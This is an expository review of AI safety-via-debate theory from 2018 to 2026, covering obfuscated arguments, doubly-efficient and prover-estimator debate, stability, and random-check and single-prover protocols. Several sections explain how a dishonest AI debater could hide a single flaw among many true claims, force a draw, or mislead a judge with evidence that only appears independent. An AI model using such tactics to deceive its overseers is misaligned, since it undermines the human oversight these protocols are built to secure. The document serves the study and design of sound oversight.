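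Holland and colleagues go further in their introduction. They call the debaters powerful and say the 2018 result shows how a weak verifier can judge claims about computations it could not carry out itself, but they do not mention optimal play or unlimited computation. A newcomer could conclude that the result holds for any two powerful debaters. None of these authors claims the theorem proves that trained debaters find the truth, so the main risk is that readers will infer it.

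The theorems can be useful for explaining failures, even though no real system meets their conditions and one reader of Hubinger's catalogue could see no obvious correspondence between the abstract model and real AI. If a debate in the theorem's form ends with the wrong answer, either the honest debater made a losing move or the judge made a mistake. The physics debates of 2019 failed partly for a different reason, an ambiguity that the theorem's game doesn't allow.

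Designers can also use the theorems to compare rules. Under the rules of feature debate, an honest debater needs 20 turns to show that 20 parts are sound. If the opponent has to name a broken part, one inspection is enough. The debaters need to know the parts for this, but they don't need unlimited computation. Optimal play can take little computation, and where it does, the argument from physical limits is no reason to doubt the result.

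## 2020 to 2024: debaters with limited computing power

A debater with limited computation may know that an opponent's conclusion is false but be unable to find the false step. This happened at OpenAI when Beth Barnes played both sides of a physics debate about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes. She was sure that without friction both pipes squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so pushed its water further. Barnes and colleagues report that the honest side was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw.

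The judge could have weighed the two arguments and preferred the simpler one about perpetual motion. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, because they doubted that weighing whole arguments would work in subjects the judge doesn't understand. Their rules narrow the debate to one small claim, and an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it.

### The missing witness and the padded count

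Barnes and colleagues describe two formal cases of this problem. In the first, the honest debater can prove that something exists but can't find it. Suppose a short program assigns 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 people to 2¹⁰⁰ lockers. Alice claims that nobody shares a locker, but Bob knows that at least two people must. She splits all the pairs of people into two equal groups and claims that neither contains a pair who share. Bob disputes one group, Alice splits it again, and they continue until one pair is left for the judge to check. If only one pair shares a locker and Bob has to guess, he must choose correctly about 199 times in a row, and the probability of that is about one in 10⁶⁰. With unlimited computing power, Bob would run the program for everyone first and always choose correctly.

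In the second case, suppose the debaters can count primes exactly in small blocks of numbers but have only a rule of thumb for larger ranges. They also know the true total for one range of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) blocks. Alice claims that this range has 1,024 more primes than it does. To divide her claim, she estimates each half with the rule of thumb, finds that the estimates add up to about 1,024 less than her total, and adds 512 to each. Each half's count is now wrong, but by less than her original total. She divides the claim the same way in every later round.

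| Rounds played | Blocks in the disputed range | Alice's average error in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 15 | 32 | 1/32 |
| 20 | 1 | 1/1,024 |

Counts are whole numbers, so an average error of 1/1,024 means that about one block in 1,024 has a count that is too high by one. The judge can check only the last block, so Bob wins about one debate in 1,024. His first ten choices cost him nothing, because both halves were false. Each of the last ten halved his chance. In general, a Bob who guesses will probably miss every error if the debate has many more rounds than log₂ of the number of errors. (The table ignores errors in the rule of thumb, which has to be fairly accurate for this to work.)

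Bob knew the true total, so he knew that Alice was lying. To win reliably, he also needed to know how the true total divides at every level. If Alice instead defends the true total, she may not know this either, but she can hide her wrong guesses about the halves in the same way. Whoever defends a total therefore usually wins, so the verdict is almost no evidence about whether the total is right.

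### Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that people could deliberately build what they called obfuscated arguments in ordinary language. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem years before. The new finding was that a dishonest debater seemed able to construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question the team was studying.

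The dishonest debater starts with an answer that may be false and looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help the argument if the judge wrongly accepts it. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true or the argument contains many useful falsehoods that nobody has identified.

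An example from formal logic shows how this hides a single flaw. "*A* implies *F*" is false only if *A* is true and *F* is false. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim *F*. She picks a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle, and makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. *A* implies *F*.

A debater defending a false statement *F* against Bob can pick a statement *A* that is equally likely to be true or false, and claim both *A* and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false, depending on *A*. To defend *A*, she picks another such statement *B* and claims that "*B* implies *A*" and that "(*B* implies *A*) implies *A*". If *A* is true, both new claims are true. If *A* is false, exactly one of them is false, depending on *B*. She defends "*A* implies *F*" in the same way with a third statement. Exactly one of the resulting four claims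 is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 levels there are about a million claims, each more than 99.9999% likely to be true. Even if Bob can prove that *F* is false, he may be unable to refute any particular claim.

Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones to a judge. The team's partial trees for honest physics arguments already had 20 to 30 claims with fewer than half the branches complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. A judge who checks one step will always find it correct in an honest argument and almost always in an obfuscated one.

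Random checks can reliably tell a sound argument from a flawed one only if the argument is short or has many flaws. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge must check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. If 100 of the 1,000 are false, fewer than 30 checks are enough. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish only arguments small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws. They thought many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind.

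The team wrote the flawed arguments itself and, when a reader asked, said it had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples show that the tactic is easy to attempt, but not how often it would beat a strong opponent.

### Replies the team considered

One reply is to reject long arguments that fail if any step is wrong, but this would also reject many honest arguments. Another is to require debaters to give the reasoning that led them to their belief. But an expert may have reached that belief by intuition, and an honest debater then has to construct a different argument that a layperson can follow.

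Cross-examination doesn't help either. It forces Alice to commit to one version of her argument, but she can do so safely because Bob doesn't know where the flaw is.

The team also let debaters state probabilities. Suppose Alice's argument requires both *A* and *B* to be true, and Bob knows only that they can't both be. If he gives each a 50% chance, he seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true. The rules therefore let him say that *A* has a 50% chance and that *B* has none if *A* is true. This describes his knowledge accurately, but he still can't show the judge a false step. As Alice divides her argument into more claims, his doubt spreads across them until it is tiny for each.

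A reader suggested a separate debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano thought this was the obvious next step, but they expected an expert's suspicion to be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that a certain approach will get messy but have no way to prove it to a judge.

A dishonest debater may need only a draw, in which neither side can find a flaw in the other's argument and the judge has no basis for choosing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way to force a draw in the older protocols.

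One reply that works is to have the debaters write out their arguments in full, so that the honest debater can search the opponent's text for an error and quote it. But this covers only arguments short enough for a debater to write. Barnes and Christiano stated this limit as follows: if the debaters can compute only what is in P, people can trust only conclusions in MA. MA is like NP, except that the algorithm that checks the proof may toss coins and make rare mistakes. This is a large step down from PSPACE and a larger one from NEXP.

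### Doubly-efficient debate

Writing everything out still leaves the judge with a very long text. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge can rely on such a text after checking one step. They call the method doubly-efficient debate because both the judge and the honest debater need to do only a feasible amount of work. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

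In this model, the problem is a computation of *T* steps, any of which may require a human judgement. For example, the computation might check a contract, with a judgement about each passage. An oracle represents these judgements, and both the debaters and the judge can query it. The debaters do so by predicting what a person would say, so only the judge's queries go to real people and take up human time.

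A protocol must let the honest debater win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The 2018 theorem did not limit the honest debater's work, so it allowed games that an honest debater could win only by searching through every possibility. Requiring the honest strategy to succeed against an opponent with unlimited computing power is a precise form of the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

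The simplest protocol has four steps:

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, including her prediction of every human judgement.
2. Bob carries out the computation himself and names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the few earlier entries on which it depends. If the step is a human judgement, the judge asks a person.
4. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

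If Alice's answer is right, she can write a text with no wrong steps, and Bob has no error to find. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob finds it by checking each step against the entries it depends on. Both do work proportional to *T* log *T*, where the factor log *T* covers keeping track of positions in the text. A human makes at most one judgement, however large *T* is. If a contract needs a million judgements of one minute each, a person would take more than eight working years to make them all, while the debate takes one minute of that person's time.

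This protocol assumes that the judge can read selected parts of the text. If the judge has to read every message, the debaters can use the midpoint game instead. In each round, Bob runs the disputed stretch of the computation to find which half is false. Each stretch is half as long as the one before, so running all of them takes about twice as many steps as the original computation. The judge's work is then proportional to *S* log *T*, where *S* is the memory that the computation uses.

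### Random judgements and stochastic simulation

The answer to a question about judgement may depend on whom the judge asks, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle answer at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. This raises a difficulty that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. If a simulation includes chance events, Alice can choose the outcomes so that every step is plausible but the whole is not. Suppose she must simulate 100 tosses of a fair coin and reports 100 heads. Bob can't object to any single toss, since heads was a possible result each time, but the probability of 100 heads is less than 10⁻³⁰.

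Irving and colleagues noted that the question could include all the random numbers, which makes the simulation deterministic. They doubted that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated process is chaotic.

The 2023 protocol makes the debaters toss the coins together. In each round:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is a 1.
2. Each debater names a random number between 0 and 1. Copies that don't know the other's choice supply the numbers.
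3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
4. The entry is 1 if the result is no greater than Alice's stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
5. Bob can stop the debate and dispute her probability.

If either debater picks a number uniformly at random, the combined result is uniformly random whatever the other does, so a dishonest Alice can't choose outcomes that suit her. She can still lie about a probability. When Bob disputes one, the judge asks many people the question and compares the share who say "yes" with the probability Alice claimed.

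Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clearly flawed methods. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

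Small errors in the probabilities can add up over a long computation, so the theorem needs a limit on how sensitive the final answer is to them. If nobody's chance of saying "yes" to any question changes by more than *δ*, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *Kδ*, where *K* measures the sensitivity. Sensitivity is low for an average and very high for whether an odd number of people said "yes". Suppose 1,000 people answer and each recorded answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The expected error in the recorded share of "yes" answers is at most 0.1 percentage points, but the odd-or-even result is wrong 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a question this sensitive to small errors is hardly worth asking.

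The bounds, up to constant factors, are as follows, where *l* is the length of a question to a person:

| Setting | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads every message | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | constant |
| Judge reads selected parts | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | constant |
| Random judgements | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

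A constant number of judgements is not necessarily a small one. With the figures in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for random judgements, the judge needs about 20 million answers to settle one dispute when *K* is 1, because the test has to detect errors of a fraction of a percentage point. When *K* is 10, the number is about 2 billion. The bound shows that the cost doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but practical debates would need a much cruder test. (The researchers also checked this theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with different constants.)

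The honest debater also wins less reliably when judgements are random. The theorem guarantees a 60% chance of the right verdict in each debate. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

### What limited debaters can settle

The basic protocol covers problems that a feasible computation with human judgements can solve. An extension covers problems whose solutions such a computation can check, which make up the versions of NP and MA that include human judgement. Alice first proposes a solution, such as a research plan with a justification for each part, and the debaters then argue over whether it passes the check. The work bound assumes that Alice already has a solution. If she can't find one, she will lose even when one exists.

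Brown-Cohen and colleagues thus stay within the limit that Barnes and Christiano had described. Obfuscated arguments do no harm here because Bob has enough computing power to check every step. But the theorem covers only answers that a person could verify by reading a complete text of feasible length. The researchers left open whether some intermediate model could handle longer arguments and still give the honest debater a feasible winning strategy.

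Even when the optimal strategy is feasible to compute, the theorem still assumes that the debater with the right answer follows it, and trained systems may not. Bob's mistakes matter less in the text protocol because he makes only one choice. If Alice plants one flaw in each text and he overlooks 1% of them, he loses about 1% of the time, whereas in the midpoint game a chance of error in every round would compound.

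When judgements are fixed, Alice can lose the debate by predicting just one of them wrongly. If her computation includes 1,000 human judgements and she predicts each correctly 99.9% of the time, she writes a perfect text only 37% of the time. Otherwise, a perfect Bob will find a mistake and win, even if her claim is true. The theorem avoids this by assuming that the debaters predict human judgement exactly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may overestimate AI systems, and ask whether approximate predictions could be enough. They also leave open what happens if people are wrong about some questions.

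In their scheme, debate continues after training, but without people. A user trusts Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't object, and so depends on Bob to find any flaw.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. The 2023 theorem doesn't need equal ability, since its honest strategy beats an opponent with unlimited computing power, but the debater with the right answer must have the skill and the incentive to play that strategy. For computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements change, Chen and colleagues replace the two debaters with a single prover, whose text the judge spot-checks. If the result survives errors in 1% of the judgements, their most efficient protocol needs a constant multiple of 100 checks, however many judgements the computation contains.

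When one wrong judgement can reverse the result and no rival debater points it out, the judge may have to check every judgement, as with the secret password. A rival therefore helps most when the result depends on one step, provided that the rival can find it. An obfuscated argument also depends on one step, but the rival can't find it.

### Machine intuition as a second oracle

An AI system may reach an answer in a few steps that no person can judge. If it relies on a rule of thumb learned from its training data, as in Barnes's example, doubly-efficient debate would require the honest debater to write out an explanation about as long as the data.

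In June 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* added a second oracle to the model to cover this case. The first oracle still represents human judgement, while the second represents the debaters' learned intuition and can answer more questions. Either oracle may reply "I don't know". A program can break any question to the second oracle into steps that people can judge, but there may be far too many steps to write out.

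Suppose Alice's computation has 1,000 steps, each of which consults her intuition, and justifying one step to a person takes another 1,000. A full explanation has a million steps. A debate in two stages looks much cheaper:

1. Alice writes out her 1,000 steps.
2. Bob disputes one of them.
3. Alice writes out the 1,000 human steps behind it.
4. Bob disputes one of those, and the judge checks it.

Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With four such levels, she would write 4,000 instead of a trillion. The researchers hoped debate could in this way use a short machine argument as a guide to a very long human one.

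The plan fails when the second oracle returns "I don't know". Alice can still write "yes" or "no" at those points. If exactly one of her 1,000 answers is false and neither debater knows which, Bob has to expand all of them to be sure of finding it. That again takes him a million steps, while Alice does no extra work.

Factoring is one example, and Barnes and Christiano had used a simpler form of it. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes, and Bob knows that it is not prime only because of a fast test. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,000 intervals, and claims that each contains no prime factor. At most two of the claims about intervals are false. If Bob could always tell which, he could use the same method to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade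 the judge that checking the proof behind the fast test is much easier than factoring. The judge would then give more weight to a failure to find a mistake in that proof.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that Bob could expose Alice's bluff with a trapdoor, a question that looks as hard as the disputed one but whose answer he knows. He multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain interval contains a factor. If she says it doesn't, he produces the factor. If she admits that she doesn't know, the judge has reason to doubt that she knew the answers in the original debate.

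A reader objected that Alice could admit ignorance about Bob's number and still claim to know about her own. The respondent conceded that the method needs some proof that the two questions are equally hard, and that nobody knew how to state this condition usefully.

Bob also can't always make a trapdoor. Suppose the problem is to find an input for which a cryptographic scrambling function gives a fixed output. To make a solved example, Bob would have to solve the problem himself. If the output can vary between questions, he can scramble any input and ask Alice for an input that gives the same output. The two problems look almost identical, and the researchers had no general rule for telling which ones allow a trapdoor. A year later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* instead set a condition on how stable the arguments themselves must be.

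## From 2025: arguments that tolerate small errors

Obfuscated arguments work because a single false step, hidden among many true ones, can make the conclusion false. If a judge accepted only arguments whose conclusions survive a few false steps, a liar would need many false steps, and a random check would have a fair chance of finding one. Two protocols from 2025 and 2026 use this idea. They let an honest debater win with feasible computation even when neither side knows where the flaw is, but they can't establish a true claim if a few false steps would overturn every argument for it.

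### Stability

Li and colleagues give an example from social science. Suppose a claim about a statistical model counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice asserts that 66 papers meet this condition. Fifty papers make a majority, so her conclusion is wrong only if at least 17 of the 66 assertions are false. If she asserts that exactly 50 papers meet the condition, one false assertion is enough to make her conclusion wrong.

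Stability measures this difference. Suppose each assertion has at most a 1% chance of being false, and the errors may be linked in any way. Among 66 assertions, the average number of errors is at most 0.66, so 17 or more errors occur at most 0.66/17, or about 3.9%, of the time. If the conclusion instead rests on 50 assertions and any single error can make it wrong, it can be wrong 50% of the time, because a different paper might be the faulty one each time.

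An argument is *ρ*-stable if errors of up to *δ* in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most *ρδ*. In the example, *ρ* is about 4 with 66 papers and 50 with 50 papers. *ρ* is 20 for the claim that all 20 critical parts of an aircraft are sound, but only 1 for the claim that one of them is broken, because that conclusion depends on the one part that Alice names. For the claim that every step of a million-step computation is correct, *ρ* is a million.

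### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a June 2025 preprint by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposed a protocol based on stability. A July 2026 version with three more authors corrected an error in the preprint's main theorem.

Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. In earlier protocols Bob had to choose which subclaim to dispute, so he lost if he couldn't find the flaw. In this protocol Alice chooses, and she gains only by finding an error in Bob's probabilities, so Bob wins if neither debater can locate a flaw.

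At the start, Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, and a random draw makes it true or false. He sees the earlier draws before he gives the next probability.
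4. An agreed rule combines the draws into an answer for the current claim. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question directly, and this answer replaces the draws. The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum, and the stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* each round.

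Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a 0% chance of being true and each subclaim a 90% chance. Because he sees the earlier draws, he can make sure that exactly one subclaim comes out false, so the draws agree with the 0% he gave the claim and Alice gains nothing. She must then pick a subclaim and say whether 90% is too high or too low. Whichever one she picks is true nine times in ten, so on average she gains nothing from either answer.

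A dishonest Bob fares worse. Suppose Alice's answer is true, her argument has *ρ* = 4 at every level, and the claim splits twice before the judge decides. The initial reward is 1/64, and the later stakes are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Bob gives her answer no chance of being right, he saves the 1/64, but he then has to choose when to return to the truth:

- If he gives accurate probabilities for the first subclaims, the draws contradict his first number and Alice earns 1/16.
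- To avoid this, he has to be wrong about some subclaim by at least 25 percentage points, because stability stops smaller errors from overturning the conclusion. If he is accurate in the next round, Alice earns a quarter of the 1/4 stake, which is again 1/16.
- If he is still inaccurate, some final question must be off by at least 1/16, and the judge's answer earns Alice that amount at full stake.

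Bob loses at least 1/16 on average with each choice, so he doesn't gain by lying. Alice wins this amount by always picking the subclaim on which Bob is most wrong, so she has to know the right answer to every subclaim.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has a part for honest provers and a part for dishonest ones, with *d* for the number of times the claim splits. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is *ρ*-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful. And for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob with limited extra computation who holds her average reward to

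(fraction of questions she answers correctly)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. An Alice who is right about 80% of questions can therefore earn only about 80% of the full reward. This second part doesn't require stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making her argument delicate or obscure.

The proof constructs Bob by starting with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers and gradually correcting them. Each step finds a test that uses Alice's strategy to tell the current probabilities from the truth, then adjusts the probabilities. The process ends when no such test can tell them apart by more than a small margin. The number of adjustments is limited, so Bob is a program of manageable size that consults Alice's strategy as it runs.

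However, each adjustment requires the true answers, which nobody has for the hard questions where people need debate, so training would have to find a good Bob by other means. The theorem proves that a feasible Bob exists but leaves open how to find him. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes this exponential-time construction as probably unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

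Bob also needs more computation than Alice. The bound on his size contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. Ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion, so the proof treats *q* as a small constant. The bound also grows with 1/*η*², so higher precision requires more computation. With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, Alice's full reward is 1/256, and *η* must be much smaller than that for the difference between honest and dishonest play to show.

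### An average, and a reply to one opponent

The theorem guarantees accuracy only on average over the questions the debaters face. Suppose at least 99% of the questions have stable arguments, and Alice can answer every subclaim for at least 99% of them. If the debaters are close enough to equilibrium, she answers more than 95% of the questions correctly. Her errors needn't be spread evenly. If 2% of the questions are about one drug, she could get all of those wrong.

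The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then gives his best reply. The proof constructs Bob's strategy against one particular strategy of Alice's, and the same probabilities might fail against another, so the guarantee is weaker than a winning strategy. Bob had a similar problem in the locker debate, where he could beat any list that Alice's copies had settled on but had no single strategy that beat them all.

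*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends that developers update Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that her rewards come from debates against a nearly best reply. It also suggests using Alice's average reward to tell whether training has worked. But a lying Alice might earn the full reward or more against a Bob who has fallen behind, so developers would need separate evidence that he is close to his best reply.

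Stability also restricts which true claims Alice can establish. One suggestion in the paper is to handle mathematical subclaims with computer-checked proofs and save debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. Even there, UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For example, a debater may have to spell out what a vague question means before presenting evidence, and a mistake there can spoil everything that follows. The theorems assume that everyone knows the right answer at such points, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

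Alice can make an argument more stable by adding evidence, provided that the pieces are independent. If nine independent pieces each point the right way 80% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. If all nine come from the same source, the majority is right only 80% of the time. UK AISI warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by offering many pieces of evidence that only look independent. The protocol has no step that checks whether they are.

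### Fractional block sensitivity

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable problem. Bob picks subclaims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion, and no longer has to estimate anything.

Suppose Alice asserts that each of *q* subclaims is true or false, and an agreed rule turns these values into an answer. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose values, if all reversed together, would reverse the answer. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that one can give to the sensitive blocks without giving any subclaim too much:

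maximise Σ *w_B* over all sensitive blocks *B*, where every *w_B* ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

A second calculation, which always gives the same number, puts weights *tᵢ* ≥ 0 on the subclaims instead and minimizes their total, while requiring every sensitive block to have a total weight of at least 1. If the minimum total is *ρ*, Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/*ρ*. When Alice's answer is wrong, her false subclaims form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse her answer. Bob therefore picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/*ρ*, without knowing which ones are false.

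In the example with 66 supporting papers out of 99, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9, and picks one of them at random. If the conclusion is wrong, he finds a false assertion at least 26% of the time. Li and colleagues round this to one in four, which is the exact figure when two-thirds of a very large number of papers support the claim. To overturn that majority, one-sixth of all the papers must be wrongly counted as support, which is one-quarter of the supporting papers.

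If 50 of 99 papers support the claim, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself. The fractional block sensitivity is therefore 50, and a random check finds a single false assertion only 2% of the time. Fractional block sensitivity is the same *ρ* as in the stability condition for prover-estimator debate, calculated at the true values of the subclaims.

### Random checks at every level

The protocol fixes a limit *ρ* and a number of levels *d*, and then proceeds as follows:

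1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. She loses if the agreed rule doesn't turn these values into her answer.
3. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above *ρ*, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random as described, and Alice defends her value for it in the same way.
5. After *d* levels, the judge answers the final question, and Alice wins if her value matches.

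If Alice's first answer is wrong, Bob exposes her with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this is 1/4³, or one in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times gives Bob at least a 95% chance of exposing the error and requires 191 human judgements. A complete search with 99 subclaims at each split would examine 99³ = 970,299 final questions. If the protocol allowed votes of 50 to 49 at every level, Bob's guaranteed chance per debate would fall to 1/50³, or one in 125,000, and he would need about 374,000 runs to reach 95%.

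Random checks don't help with a computation in which every step matters. In the midpoint game, both halves of each claim must be correct, so *ρ* is 2 at each level and Bob does no better than if he tossed coins.

Bob's task is much easier than in the 2018 game, where he had to know which subclaim was false. He now only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. For a majority vote, the weights follow from symmetry, but an arbitrary rule for 99 subclaims could have close to 2⁹⁹ sensitive blocks, and Bob would need a shortcut. Bob's rule requires no private knowledge or desire to win, so a neutral program could follow it in his place, and the protection against lies wouldn't depend on how well anyone had trained a rival. A Bob who knows of a flaw can still go straight to it and win far more often.

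### Guarantees for every question

An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run, whatever Bob does. Bob's rule gives him the stated chance of winning against any lying Alice, however powerful. Neither strategy has to change with the opponent. Both guarantees apply to each question separately, so errors can't concentrate in one part of the subject, as they can in prover-estimator debate.

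Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both sides. A dominant strategy is normally a best reply to every opponent. Bob's random rule doesn't meet that definition, because he would do better by going directly to a flaw he knew about. With enough repetitions, his rule is a winning strategy in the sense of the 2018 theorem, apart from a small chance of failure. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when each side can learn one strategy that works against every opponent.

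Alice's answers have to be much more accurate than her argument requires. Suppose she wrongly counts one paper among the 66, but her claim is still true. Bob picks that paper in one run out of 66, and Alice must then defend a false subclaim. If she always loses those runs, she loses 1.5% of all runs. If her claim were false, she would only be guaranteed to lose at least 1.6%. Rerunning the debate therefore can't reliably show whether her claim is true, even if the judge allows her a few losses. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that she answers every subclaim correctly.

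The rule for combining subclaims must also be right. In the example, the judge has agreed that a majority of sound papers settles the matter. If the whole field shares a mistaken method and the judge still calls its papers sound, the verdict will be false even if both debaters play perfectly.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues prove that the need for *ρ*^*d* human answers is unavoidable, up to a constant factor, when human judgement is a black box that can only be questioned. Their proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole tree of subclaims and may talk to Alice without limit. If every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and all the final questions differ, the checker needs at least (1 − 2*e*)*ρ*^*d* human answers to be right with probability 1 − *e* whatever those answers are, for any *e* below one-half. With *ρ* = 4, three levels and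 a 5% chance of error, the checker needs at least 58 answers, compared with 191 in the protocol.

The proof resembles the argument about secret passwords. No matter how the checker spreads its questions, some set of final answers receives only a small share of them, even though reversing every answer in that set would change the conclusion. The checker would therefore probably miss the change.

The 58 answers include any that Bob obtains by predicting human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one answer from a real person. This doesn't contradict the bound, because Bob has checked every other step himself. On the tree with 99 subclaims per split, he would have to check 970,299 final questions. That may be feasible, but the work grows by a factor of 99 with each further level.

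A protocol could do better only by exploiting something about how people judge. Arithmetisation would require reading the "code" of human judgement, which Li and colleagues think implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

### Reading less of the debate

*Debate is efficient with your time*, a February 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, analyzes a different quantity, the amount a judge must read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and transcript together, to reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly. The transcript may be any length.

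Suppose a circuit with 2²⁰ logic gates, about a million, can compute the verdict from the question and the debate. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge can then settle the debate by reading 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate Bob chose, one for its value, and two for its inputs. The number of bits the judge reads therefore grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size.

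For a question a million bits long, the judge must read at least about 20 bits if every bit of the question can matter. The researchers conclude that 20 bits are also enough, however hard the problem, but the upper bound depends on how complicated the original judge was. A judging circuit with *n*² gates, where *n* is the length of the question, gives a bound of 43 bits, and one with *n*⁵ gates gives 103. Both are still tiny, and reading randomly chosen bits can't save the judge more than a few.

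This saves the judge time but does not make the debaters' task easier. Alice and Bob must first play out the original PSPACE debate, and the honest debater must win it. The method also assumes that everyone knows the judge's circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computation or the judge is an opaque system such as a language model.

### Removing the rival

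The single-prover proofs that Chen and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026 also rely on tolerance for errors. Their cheapest protocol is for *ε*-robust computations, whose results survive errors in up to a fraction *ε* of the human judgements, and it has four steps:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of every question to a person and every answer.
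2. It proves, with an existing cryptographic method, that it has a list of questions and answers that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
3. The judge picks 2/*ε* entries at random, and the prover reveals them with evidence that they match the fingerprint.
4. The judge checks these answers with people and accepts the claim if they are all correct.

The fingerprint stops the prover from changing its list after it learns which entries the judge will check. If *ε* is 1%, a false result requires errors in more than 1% of the answers. In that case, 200 random checks miss all the errors at most 13% of the time, and 300 checks miss them all at most 5% of the time.

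This version doesn't require any rival to play well, but it protects the judge only against provers with feasible computing power, because a more powerful cheater might break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but these require more communication. They also require more human judgements when later questions depend on earlier answers.

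The judge rejects after a single mismatch, so an honest prover who occasionally mispredicts people would sometimes fail. The judge could relax this rule more safely than the judge in the protocol of Li and colleagues could. Over 1,000 checks, a prover who gets one answer in 1,000 wrong averages one mismatch, while a false result with *ε* = 1% produces more than ten on average. A judge who allowed up to four mismatches could usually tell the two apart.

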